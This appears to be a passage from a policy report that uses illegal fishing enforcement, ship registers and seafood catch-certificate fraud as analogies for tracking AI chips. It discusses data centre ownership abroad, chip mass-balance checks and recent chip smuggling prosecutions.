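Analysts then had trouble following the ship, because its AIS used an identity number that other ships were also broadcasting, so it seemed to be in almost 100 places at once. According to Stop Illegal Fishing's *The hunt for the fish pirates who exploit the sea* (2019), a reposted BBC feature, they picked out the right AIS track by finding the only one that fitted a satellite radar image of the ship at anchor off Maputo. They sent Interpol a position every four hours, and in April 2018 an Indonesian patrol boat intercepted the ship near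 Sumatra with 600 gillnets on board.

*The one that got away* (Da Costa, 2018) reported that the ship had by then used eight flags. Its official record lists only six national flags, so the crew probably claimed some without registering the ship anywhere. An Indonesian court sentenced the captain to four months in prison and a fine of about £10,800, while a single trip could bring in $6 million of fish. Investigators suspected that the real owner was a Russian with an office in South Korea, but the owner on paper was a company in Belize. The published accounts mention no penalty for any owner.

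Information also moved slowly between fisheries bodies. The Indian Ocean tuna commission added the ship to its own blacklist in December 2019, and the north-west Atlantic organisation did so in October 2023, more than five years after Indonesia seized it.

### Permanent numbers, shared records and port controls

The IMO introduced its permanent ship numbers in 1987 to prevent fraud, and the *STS-50*'s number made it possible to reconstruct this history. But no global rule requires fishing vessels to have a number, and only some industrial vessels have one. A number is also useful only if officers compare it with the hull, so Stop Illegal Fishing wants photographs of vessels made public. Like an IMO number, an AI chip's cryptographic key would not reveal who owns the chip.

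Since 2004 the IMO has also given numbers to the companies that own and manage ships of 100 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. Bengtsson and colleagues propose adding these numbers to the Global Record, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO)'s worldwide database of vessel information. An officer could then look up every ship under one company number, though this would reveal little about an owner who set up a new company for each ship. The Global Record also relies on governments for its entries, and a flag State that neglects its fleet has little reason to report on it well. In 2023, Global Fishing Watch's researchers described the record as still being filled.

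To reveal who is behind a paper company, Bengtsson and colleagues would have authorities require every licence applicant to name its beneficial owner publicly. Ghana's experience suggests that owners might evade such a rule. Its law bars foreigners from owning Ghana-flagged trawlers, yet Le Billon and colleagues report that Chinese companies are the beneficial owners of many of them, behind Ghanaian front companies. Ghana loses an estimated $14.4 million to $23.7 million a year in fees and penalties. An owner willing to use a front to evade a ban would probably also have it sign a false disclosure form, so officials would need to check who paid for the ship and who receives its profits.

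The Port State Measures Agreement avoids the question of ownership by letting a port State inspect a foreign vessel or turn it away even if the flag State objects. The treaty took effect in 2016. By September 2026, its 86 parties were carrying out more than 22,000 inspections a year in almost 700 ports, according to Maritimafrica's *FAO Members celebrate 10th anniversary of landmark fisheries treaty* (2026). China joined in 2025 (FAO, 2025). Equatorial Guinea, whose flag toothfish poachers once favoured, joined the same year (FAO, *Equatorial Guinea becomes Party to the PSMA*, 2025).

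The number of inspections measures effort, not how much illegal fish the inspectors stopped. Selig and colleagues found that vessels with riskier characteristics may visit the treaty's members less often. They also found that 48 per cent of fishing vessels that had met a carrier at sea went on to low-risk ports, compared with 22 per cent of those that had not, perhaps because they had already moved any suspicious catch to the carrier. Port States also have to be able to hold a ship once they have it, which both China and Mozambique failed to do with the STS-50.

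### Who runs data centres outside the United States

The company that runs a data centre is often foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 data centre projects, built and planned, in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects were worth $360 billion. The data came from news, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. Few projects had published their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough substitute for computing power.

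| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common among the projects, and governments had a stake in nearly all the supercomputers. Many of these governments wanted local data centres so they would depend less on foreigners. But American companies operated, owned, funded or supplied projects that made up 93 per cent of AI investment.

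Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim authority over. They took an outside estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil and added the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76 per cent.

This figure could be too low or too high. If American companies also ran every project without a known operator, the total would be 93 per cent. But China publishes little about its data centres. If the dataset omits Chinese projects worth half as much as everything in it, the American share of foreign investment would drop to 32 per cent and the total to 69 per cent. The estimate also predates much of the recent building boom, and some of the planned projects may never open.

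### Several governments with a claim on one chip

International law allows a State to regulate what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and what its citizens and companies do anywhere (the nationality principle). Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

Suppose a chip is in Malaysia. A leasing company in Singapore owns it, an American cloud company operates it, and a laboratory in Shanghai rents it over the internet. At least four governments have some claim:

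| Connection to the chip | Government | What it can do most easily | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Malaysia | Inspect the building or cut its power | Who is using the chip remotely |
| Owner | Singapore | Demand accounts and block a sale | What the operator does with the chip |
| Operator | United States | Demand customer records or close an account | Who is behind the customer's company |
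| Remote user | China | Question or punish the laboratory | Which chips the laboratory rents |

The United States may have a second claim through its export rules if an American company designed the chip. None of these claims guarantees control. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. If Washington demanded the operator's customer records and Malaysia forbade their release, for instance, the operator would have to break one country's law.

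The flag state is clearly responsible for a ship on the high seas, even if it fails to act. A chip's site, owner and operator may be in different countries, and each government may assume another is watching. A registry could prevent this by recording all three separately and stating which government must act first when something is wrong. The natural default is the government of the country where the chip is located, because its inspectors can reach the hardware.

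### Why remote use weakens a register of places

A fishing crew has to be where the fish are, so a ship's position is strong evidence of what its crew might be doing. A chip's position is much weaker evidence about its user, who can rent it from another country. The Shanghai laboratory could rent chips in Malaysia in the morning and in Norway in the afternoon, and every entry in a register of chip locations would still be correct.

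The register would still put an upper bound on the number of chips in use. If officials know that a country holds 50,000 chips, they know that customers cannot be using 500,000 there. But the register would not show how the 50,000 are divided among users, which officials would need to know to enforce a rule about who may train a large model.

Operators are best placed to fill this gap. A cloud company knows which account used how many chips for how long, because it bills for that use. Richardson and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that operators keep records for governments, verify what AI companies report about their computing and enforce the rules. But they define operators to include both companies that sell cloud services and companies that only run a building. A company that only runs the building may rent space to a tenant who brings its own servers, in which case it knows how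 much electricity the tenant uses but little about the tenant's customers.

The customer on the bill can also be a shell company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, has faced questions about its ownership. A laboratory could open ten accounts through ten companies, each too small to attract attention, much as shipowners give each vessel its own company. A cloud company might notice that the accounts share a payment source or run parts of one job, but only if all ten are its customers. To add up accounts across several cloud companies, a registry would need each cloud company to report its large users and name their beneficial owners.

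### Will AI havens follow the shipping pattern?

Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, predicted that AI companies would escape regulation as shipowners and tax evaders do. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that wants to sell election disinformation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, trains it on data from a country with weak privacy laws, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey, so no single government sees the whole operation. Nussbaum adds that if owners can put huge, easily tracked ships beyond effective regulation, digital systems should be even harder to control.

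Small countries earn money from lenient registers, and the toothfish records show that owners changed registers again each time a government became stricter. Evasion is easier with AI compute than at sea because remote access lets a customer switch to computers in another country without moving any equipment.

The comparison with ships is weaker for the data centres themselves. A flag is a legal choice that has little to do with where a ship works. Togo could sell its flag through an office in Greece because the buyers needed only paperwork. The host of a large data centre has to provide land, cooling and a great deal of electricity for years. Even willing hosts struggle. Of the projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, 12 per cent had run into delays, cancellations or other serious trouble, mostly because of local politics and regulation or shortages of money, power, staff or chips.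 An operator that dislikes a new law cannot move the building elsewhere, so the host has more power over a data centre than a flag State has over a ship.

A haven would also need chip suppliers. Every AI project whose hardware Richardson and colleagues could identify used American-designed chips. Exporters could therefore refuse to supply sites whose governments ignore the rules, much as port States refuse to serve fishing vessels. Refusal would take longer to have an effect on compute, because a ship needs fuel within weeks, whereas installed chips can run for years without replacement. It would also become less effective as Chinese chips became a real alternative.

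Owners sometimes move towards stricter rules. The European Union accepts fish from carriers only if it has approved their flag States, and Bengtsson and colleagues report that 16 carriers left the flags of Liberia and Vanuatu for approved ones. Those owners valued access to the best customers more than a lenient register. Cloud companies might likewise accept stricter rules to secure a steady supply of new chips.

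Nussbaum conceded in 2023 that the most capable systems belonged to large companies with much to lose, and his forecast depended on smaller organisations acquiring them. Large havens full of unregulated chips therefore seem less likely than havens where companies and customers can rent ordinary, well-run data centres with few questions about who they are. There is little direct evidence either way, because there are few binding limits on computing to escape. The first test will come when one country restricts large training runs and its neighbours do not. If newly formed companies then rent more computing in the neighbouring countries while the number of chips there stays the same, a register that records only where chips are will not show the change.

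## Fraud in catch certificates

A vessel register lists ships and their owners, but it doesn't show where the fish in a particular container came from. Catch documentation schemes are meant to show this with certificates that accompany the fish through trade. Auditors, police and journalists have found that much of the cheating in these schemes consists of selling more fish than the certificates cover, which officials can in principle detect by simple addition.

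### From landing to import

When a ship lands its catch, the captain or owner fills in a certificate with the ship's details, the catch area, the dates, the species and the weight. An official of the flag State should compare these details with the ship's licence, quota and reported positions before validating the certificate. Officials in other countries depend heavily on this check because they see the paperwork long after the ship has returned to sea.

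The owner then sells 60 tonnes to a factory and 40 tonnes to a wholesaler. In a well-designed scheme, each buyer gets a new document linked to the original certificate, and the system deducts each sale from the 100 tonnes. The factory fillets its share and records the weights before and after in a processing statement. When the fillets reach another country, the importer submits the documents and an officer decides whether they match the shipment.

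People cheat at every step. Le Billon and colleagues describe crews that mix illegal fish with legal fish on board, or land their catch in several ports to stay within quota limits. Others declare a cheaper species, or one for which they have more quota. Some sell whole fish but report the much lower weight the fish would have without heads and guts. Transfers between ships are especially hard to check afterwards. Even in the closely regulated tuna fishery of the western and central Pacific, outsiders could not verify the vast majority of these transfers from public data.

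### Toothfish, bluefin tuna and the European market

CCAMLR, the treaty body for Antarctic waters, has run a certificate scheme for toothfish since 2000. The flag State confirms each landing, an official in the port certifies it, and every later export gets its own document. CCAMLR's secretariat keeps the records in one electronic system, so a government that receives an export document can trace it back to the landing. The scheme has the advantage of covering a valuable fish that relatively few ships catch.

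A genuine certificate could still contain a false origin. In the early 2000s, operators declared large toothfish catches from part of the western Indian Ocean just outside CCAMLR's waters, and CCAMLR's scientists doubted that the area held so many toothfish. The weights on such certificates could add up perfectly, so officials needed ship positions and knowledge of the fish stock to challenge the declared origin.

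The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) introduced certificates for bluefin tuna in 2008 and moved them to a shared electronic system in 2016. Mediterranean crews catch bluefin in nets and tow them live in cages to farms, where the fish fatten for months before slaughter. The certificate therefore records transfers into cages and the harvest as well as sales.

The European Union's scheme, which has applied since 2010, covers nearly all wild marine fish imported from outside the bloc. *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (European Court of Auditors, 2022) found it more comprehensive than the American and Japanese systems, mainly because a flag State must validate a certificate for every consignment. But the EU had no common database. Norway, the United States and the United Kingdom sent electronic certificates, while importers of fish from other countries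 sent scans of paper ones to whichever national authority handled the shipment.

| | Toothfish (CCAMLR) | Bluefin tuna (ICCAT) | European Union before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish covered | Toothfish | Atlantic bluefin tuna | Nearly all imported wild marine fish |
| Where officials keep the records | One electronic system | One electronic system since 2016 | Separate national files, mostly on paper |
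| How the records follow the fish | Linked export documents | Entries for caging, harvest and trade | Copies of the certificate and processing statements |
| A quantity or fact that is hard to check | True catch area | Weight gained on farms | Total use of one certificate across countries |

The United States chose a lighter design, the Seafood Import Monitoring Program, which makes importers report where certain fish came from and keep records that officials can audit, but doesn't require foreign governments to validate them. According to the European auditors, in 2022 it covered 13 types of seafood and nearly half of American seafood imports. NOAA, the agency that runs the programme, proposed adding more species that year, then withdrew the proposal in 2023 to review the whole programme. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider ways of improving it, including better targeting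 of high-risk shipments.

### One certificate for two consignments

The separate national files made it easy to export more fish than a certificate covered. Suppose an exporter has a valid certificate for 100 tonnes of tuna. He sends 80 tonnes to Spain with one copy and 80 tonnes to Italy with another. Officers in both countries accept the shipments because each is under 100 tonnes, and neither country's file shows that the total is 160.

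A mass balance across both countries gives a different answer. If Q is the certified weight and q₁, q₂ and so on are the weights of the consignments that use the certificate, then an honest exporter must satisfy

q₁ + q₂ + … ≤ Q.

The two entries total 160 tonnes (80 + 80), but the certificate covers only 100, so at least 60 tonnes have no valid certificate. Only someone with access to both entries can discover this. A ban on using any certificate twice would also stop the fraud, but it would prevent an honest exporter from sending 60 tonnes to Spain and 40 to Italy under the same certificate.

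The EU built its CATCH database partly to stop people from reusing a certificate for several consignments bound for the EU, according to the Council of the EU. The database cannot prevent reuse when some of the consignments go elsewhere. If the exporter sent the second 80 tonnes to Japan, the database would show only 80 tonnes used, and the Japanese authorities would need access to it to notice the overlap.

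### Processing yields and farmed tuna

The sum becomes less exact once a factory cuts up the fish. Suppose a factory gets 40 tonnes of fillets from 100 tonnes of whole fish, but officials accept yields of up to 50 per cent because yields vary with the species, the season and the workers' skill. The factory can then make another 10 tonnes of fillets from 25 tonnes of uncertified fish, and export all 50 tonnes on a certificate for 100 tonnes of fish.

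The general formula for the whole fish that a factory can hide in this way is

hidden fish = Q × (accepted yield ÷ true yield − 1).

A tolerance of ten percentage points lets the factory increase its certified supply by a quarter. Officials could set a tighter limit, but they would then reject honest factories with unusually good yields. They could also inspect the factory and measure the yield, which is more reliable but takes far longer than reading a form.

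Farmed bluefin tuna pose the opposite problem because they gain weight after capture. If 100 tonnes of tuna enter a cage and officials accept growth of 30 per cent, a farmer whose fish grew by only 20 per cent can add 10 tonnes of illegal tuna at harvest. Counting the fish as well as weighing them helps, because feeding doesn't increase their number, but someone has to count them accurately as they swim from one net to another.

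### Operation Tarantelo

Spanish police found a large fraud of this kind in the bluefin trade. The Guardia Civil (2018), a national police force, announced that it and its partners in Malta, Italy and France had broken up a network that sold illegally caught tuna in Spain. Its statement reports 79 arrests in the headline but 76 in the text. Officers carried out 49 searches and inspections and seized more than 80 tonnes of tuna.

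The companies involved used their legal business as cover, flying some legal tuna from Malta to Spain while trucks carried a larger quantity of illegal tuna under the same documents. Investigators found papers with identical contents at different points of sale. According to Euro Weekly News' *FISHY BUSINESS* (2019), which relied on the Spanish outlet El Confidencial, boats from several countries had exceeded their quotas, and forged papers presented their catch as tuna fattened on Maltese farms.

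Another route carried tuna from Italy to Spain, all of it illegal and without any documents. Inside Spain, the network separated fish with papers from fish without them and charged different prices for the two. A certificate evidently had some commercial value, but the network could still sell fish without one.

The police estimated that the network handled at least 1,250 tonnes of legal Maltese tuna a year and more than 2,500 tonnes of illegal tuna. At a minimum profit of €5 per kilogram, the illegal fish would have earned at least €12.5 million a year. Press reports often give €25 million, and some count nearly all the tuna as illegal. Officers seized 80 tonnes, about 3 per cent of the estimated illegal trade for one year.

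If a shared system had deducted every sale from the Maltese certificates, the legal balance would have run out after about a third of the combined tonnage was sold. ICCAT's electronic system was already operating by then, but a shared database was evidently not enough, because it can only subtract the sales that somebody enters. A truck from France to Spain does not normally stop for customs, and a wholesaler who accepts a printed copy may never look up the balance.

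Pew Charitable Trusts' *Huge fishing bust exposes weaknesses in bluefin tuna management* (2018) reports that the Guardia Civil noticed unusual activity in the trade and learned that people were getting food poisoning from badly refrigerated tuna. According to National Geographic, some drivers panicked and dumped their loads by the roadside. The case therefore doesn't seem to have begun with a discrepancy in the certificates either. They were probably more useful afterwards, when investigators could compare copies from different sellers.

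The case was under investigation for nearly six years before a judge ordered eight people and 12 companies to stand trial in July 2024, according to Undercurrent News' *Spanish court moves to trial for Ricardo Fuentes, other firms* (2024). SeafoodSource's *Ricardo Fuentes, Pescnortmar Group ordered to stand trial for bluefin tuna smuggling* reports an allegation that Malta's director-general of fisheries took bribes to protect the scheme. The court order also accuses a member of the Guardia Civil of passing on confidential information. The defendants can contest these accusations. If the bribery allegation is true, a better database would have helped less, because a corrupt official can create an authentic certificate for illegal fish.

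### Estimates from trade statistics

Prosecutions show how people commit fraud, but not what share of all fish is illegal. Researchers can estimate that share by comparing the catch that fleets report with the imports that countries record. Bluefin suits this method because Japan accounts for about three-quarters of the world market, so its import statistics cover most of the trade.

The comparison depends on the same yields that customs officers have trouble with. Suppose importers record 12,000 tonnes of fillets and fleets report a catch of 20,000 tonnes. If fillets make up 60 per cent of a whole fish, the two figures match. If they make up 50 per cent, the fleets must have caught 24,000 tonnes and failed to report 4,000. Frozen fish from earlier years and weight that fish gain on farms can also create a gap without fraud.

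Such errors probably cannot explain the scale of the problem before ICCAT introduced its certificates. World Fishing's *International fraud* reported that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists estimated that more than one in three bluefin caught between 1998 and 2007 entered a black market worth at least $400 million a year. A French captain told the journalists, "Everyone cheated." The estimate is a baseline from before the certificates, but it cannot be compared with Tarantelo's tonnage to measure improvement, because that tonnage comes from one network.

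Estimates for whole markets are just as hard to compare. Le Billon and colleagues cite an estimate that $1.5 billion of the EU's $23.5 billion in seafood imports in 2007, about 6 per cent, was linked to IUU fishing. They also cite estimates of $2.4 billion for American imports in 2019 and between 12 and 18 per cent of the value of Japan's wild seafood imports. The European figure predates the EU's certificates. The American figure is for the second year of the Seafood Import Monitoring Program, so illegal fish were apparently still entering in quantity. However, the programme covered half of imports, so it could hardly have kept them all out.

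### The European auditors' findings

In 2019, European authorities received around 285,000 catch certificates and 35,000 processing statements. They rejected 29 imports, or about one for every 10,000 certificates. The European Court of Auditors found that the main reasons were missing certificates and mismatches between documents and products.

So few rejections could mean that the scheme had deterred nearly all illegal imports, or that officials were missing them. The second explanation must be a good part of the reason. If the scheme had removed nine-tenths of the illegal share estimated for 2007, and illegal consignments were of average value, about 1,800 of the 285,000 certificates would still have covered illegal fish. That estimate is rough, but it would have to be more than 60 times too high to match the 29 rejections.

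The auditors also found that officials often checked very little. EU countries reported checking about 64 per cent of the certificates, but some checked only basics, such as whether the stamp and signature were valid. Officials asked flag States for more information just over 1,000 times. Some flag States answered fully, while others only confirmed that the certificate was valid and refused to send further documents. Hungary, Romania, Sweden and Slovakia did not ask any country outside the EU for more information between 2016 and 2019.

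EU countries checked certificates to different standards. Spain had a dedicated online system with automated checks, and a specialist unit examined certificates with errors. Denmark recorded scanned documents in a spreadsheet. Sweden did not check certificates from one low-risk country that supplied more than 80 per cent of its imports. Because fish could move freely within the EU once one country had accepted them, the auditors warned of "control shopping", in which importers bring fish in through the country with the weakest checks.

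Inspections of fish landed directly in EU ports found more problems. Inspectors examined about 20 per cent of these landings on average and detected infringements in 11 per cent of cases, most of them reporting offences. This infringement rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the ships in port differed from the suppliers of container cargo and a late report does not necessarily mean the fish was illegal. Still, an inspector in port can compare the documents with the fish in the hold, which an officer checking only a scanned document cannot do.

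The auditors studied the control system but did not test a sample of fish, so their report cannot establish how many certificates were false. Much of their data came from the national authorities whose work they assessed. The report is better evidence of where fraud could go undetected than of how much fraud there was.

The EU has had more visible success pressuring flag States. By the time of the audit, it had given 27 countries a yellow card and lifted 14 of those warnings after reforms. Thailand received a yellow card in 2015, then introduced new fisheries laws, criminal penalties and better tracking of landings and processing, and the EU lifted the warning in 2019. Six countries received a red card, but their vessels could escape the resulting ban by changing flags. About half of the 27 countries sold little or no fish to the EU anyway.

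### CATCH in its first year

The first version of CATCH was ready in 2019, but no EU country used it. Authorities in the four countries the auditors examined saw little benefit in using it unless all the other countries did too. A database that detects duplicates is of little use to the first country that joins, because there are no other countries' entries to compare. The EU solved this by making CATCH compulsory within the bloc in January 2026.

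Making CATCH compulsory did not bring all the records online at their source. If an exporting country does not use the system, the importer's side has to submit the documents, according to *CATCH*, from Lithuania's Fisheries Service. In practice, somebody in Europe often copies data from a foreign document into the database. The software can check whether the copied figures are consistent, but not whether the information in the original certificate was true. If a forger changed the number on a copied certificate, CATCH might treat it as a new document until someone asked the flag State.

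Importers complained about the extra work from the beginning. In January one told China Daily that the system accepted files only up to 2 megabytes, although some certificates ran to 80 pages and were much larger. The Fish Site's *EU urged to stabilise CATCH platform for fish imports* reports that the EU's Market Advisory Council, which represents the seafood trade and other interests, raised problems with manual copying, missing reference data, delays and practices that differed between countries. The council still supported the system and wanted the EU to connect it directly to other countries' databases.

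The EU postponed some requirements. NOAA Fisheries told American exporters to expect a six-month grace period for providing details of the fishing gear, the extended catch area and the signature of the captain or licence holder. In July the EU extended its concessions for American exports to 30 November (Ohlemeier, 2026, *National Fisheries Institute Applauds Extension of EU Catch Certificate Flexibilities*). In early December the trade body Seafood Europe welcomed another extension of some transitional arrangements, with deadlines spread into 2027 (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Seafood Europe Welcomes CATCH Extension But Warns Structural Issues Remain*).

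The most detailed complaints came from Alaska. Ohlemeier (2026), in *Survey*, reports the Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute's finding that 94 per cent of responding exporters had suffered disruption and higher costs, and that 75 per cent had redirected products or were considering it. Some shipments needed more than 140 pages of documents. The institute has an obvious interest in looser rules, and exporters with problems may have been more likely to respond. Still, the institute plausibly attributes the problems to factories that mix the catch of many boats and so cannot easily trace each box of fillets to the boat that supplied it.

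Alaskan processors want to report a factory's combined catch instead of tracing each vessel, and they want the EU to revise its mass-balance rules, which they call unreliable. Combined reporting would save work but make it harder to find one illegal boat among the suppliers. Seafood Europe argues more convincingly that the rules may encourage companies to invent details they cannot supply truthfully. All these accounts measure delay and expense, but none counts the duplicate or forged certificates CATCH has stopped, so they cannot show whether the system is reducing fraud.

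### A mass balance for AI chips

A chip registry could use a much simpler sum:

chips that pass final testing = chips on the register + recorded losses.

Unsold stock counts as registered to the designer, and recorded losses are chips that have been destroyed or reported stolen. Suppose a designer's suppliers produce 1,000,000 working chips, the register lists 985,000 and the recorded losses come to 14,000. Then 1,000 chips are missing, and officials could identify each one and question its last recorded holder. The same gap of 0.1 per cent would be meaningless in a fish factory, where officials may not know the yield to within 10 per cent.

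Chips suit this method because they stay whole, don't gain weight and can carry serial numbers. The first entries could come directly from factory testing equipment, so nobody would have to retype them from a scan. If a buyer later presented an identifier the factory had never issued, the registry would reject it at once. The record would also need far fewer details than a catch certificate, so people would be less tempted to make some up.

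The registry has to start counting chips at the right point in production. Chipmakers print many chips on each silicon wafer, and some are always defective. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each, it makes 420,000 working chips if 70 per cent of them work and 480,000 if 80 per cent do. If the registry doesn't know which figure is right, a dishonest factory could hide up to 60,000 chips. Counting finished chips after testing avoids this problem only if the registry can trust the factory's test records.

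Purchases of other parts offer a check on those records. An 80-gigabyte H100 in its standard server version uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make most of the world's supply. A designer that declared one million of these chips but bought six million stacks would have to account for the extra million stacks, though spares, defects and stock would explain some of them. This check is a bit like MIMRA's exchange of figures with Thai canneries, because the second figure comes from a company that was not involved in producing the first.

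### Where the chip count fails

The register's totals could balance even if the chips were not where it places them. Illegal fish add to the legal supply, so the quantity on sale exceeds the certified quantity, but a diverted chip remains in the total. If a dealer registers 500 chips in Malaysia and sends them to China, the register still contains 500 chips. Smugglers can support the entry with false paperwork, as some fish traders do.

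Somebody therefore has to compare the list with the hardware. An inspector need not examine every chip. If a fraction f of a data centre's chips is missing and the inspector checks n identifiers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of chips are missing, a check of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. The operator must not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose, or it could borrow them from another site for the day.

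Chips are easier to hide as recorded losses. A recycling company could certify that it destroyed 5,000 chips, destroy 4,500 and sell the rest, and the totals would still balance. The registry could look for unusually high failure rates. If 3 per cent of chips normally fail in a year, a customer with 2,000 chips should report about 60 failures, give or take about eight. A report of 120 would justify an inspection, though a bad batch or poor cooling could be the cause. But the registry would miss a few false failures, since a total of 65 is within the normal range. Witnessed destruction is therefore the more dependable check, at least for large batches.

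Sales of whole servers create another gap. Many AI servers hold eight chips, but customs forms and invoices list the number of servers, not chips. A reseller could buy 100 servers, replace two chips in each with older or broken ones, and sell the servers on. An officer who counted the servers would find all 100, even though 200 of the original chips were missing. Counting in larger units saves paperwork but makes substitution harder to see, and Alaska's processors would create the same problem by reporting a factory's combined catch.

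To prevent such fraud, the registry would have to link each server to the identifiers of the chips inside it. Software can usually read these identifiers without anyone opening the machine, but a dishonest seller could falsify the output unless each chip proved its identity with its own cryptographic key. Legitimate repairs would also change which chips a server contains, so officials would have to tolerate some delay in updating the registry.

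Separate national registers would bring back the problem of the two consignments. A dealer could register a chip in Malaysia, then sell it to a buyer in the United Arab Emirates who registered it there. Both countries would have a valid entry, and each might count the chip in its total. A shared register would reveal the duplicate as soon as the second entry arrived, if both countries used the same identifier. The history of CATCH suggests that governments would be slow to join such a register voluntarily, because early members would bear the cost while the duplicates remained in countries that had not joined. A chip designer could avoid much of the delay by making registration a condition of warranty and repair from the first sale.

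## Diverted AI chips in court cases and trade records

Smugglers already know how to deceive inspectors who check hardware against records. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Customs and purchasing records reveal other shipments, and researchers have tried to estimate how many chips went unnoticed.

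### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

The largest case became public in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Fortune (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro, which prosecutors have not accused of wrongdoing.

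According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and declared itself their end user. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of servers went to China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers, but that figure covers everything Company-1 bought.

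The manufacturer's own compliance staff audited Company-1's warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had prepared for such checks with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the machines already in China. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. In their announcement, prosecutors did not explain what first made officials suspicious, but according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment.

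Sun, one of the three men, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two.

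The fraud resembles the one in Madagascar, where the captain of the *STS-50* gave a false IMO number for a real ship, except that the brokers allegedly put genuine serial numbers on dummy servers. A register of serial numbers would not have exposed them, because an inspector would have found the right stickers in the right warehouse. A register of cryptographic keys could have, since a dummy cannot answer a request to prove its identity, but only if the inspector had insisted on switching the machines on.

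Registry staff could also have flagged the sale before it went through by asking where the servers would run. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, those chips would have needed at least 80 megawatts, enough to supply a very large data centre. Prosecutors say Company-1 could neither store nor use so many servers. A fisheries officer would be similarly suspicious of a small boat that declared more fish than its hold could carry.

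Smugglers were using copied labels before this case. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee quotes a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers duplicated the serial numbers of smuggled servers and attached them to other servers before inspections. Two ships broadcasting the same MMSI can be detected because both are transmitting, but a smuggled server in China sends the registry nothing, so the server in the warehouse with the copied number looks genuine.

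### Orders that failed and a plea deal

In a second case from March 2026, the chips never left the supplier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. In April 2024, English tried to order 500 servers through a second Thai company and certified the end user, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. Neither that order nor an earlier one went through. Investigators later obtained text messages in which the three allegedly discussed "fake" corporate niceties to help the purchases succeed.

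Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. This is a fair defence of its screening in this case, though Company-1 apparently passed similar checks for more than a year. The use of a second Thai company resembles the way toothfish poachers changed flags when the old one became a liability. A register of chips would have had nothing to record here. The next seller might have learned that the same people were behind a new name from a register of buyers and their beneficial owners, if it included refused orders.

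The quantities defendants admit can be far smaller than those prosecutors allege. A company called Hao Global is believed to have sent 1,776 H100s to China, according to Epoch AI, which took the figure from a plea deal. That is about 2 per cent of the number of chips Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro case.

### Customs and purchasing records

Court cases depend on investigators having found a suspect. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that also investigates illegal fishing, instead looked for traces of restricted chips in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Its September 2026 report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. They averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price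 of one eight-chip server, which makes this trade very different from the one alleged at Company-1.

Shipping chips through a third country resembles landing illegal toothfish in a port where officials check little. A registry would have exposed many of these 50 shipments if customs officers had checked each declaration against it, because the papers named the chips. An officer would have seen that a chip registered in Malaysia was on its way to Hong Kong without permission. However, the sample is unrepresentative because Kondi counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and a careful smuggler would have described them as something else.

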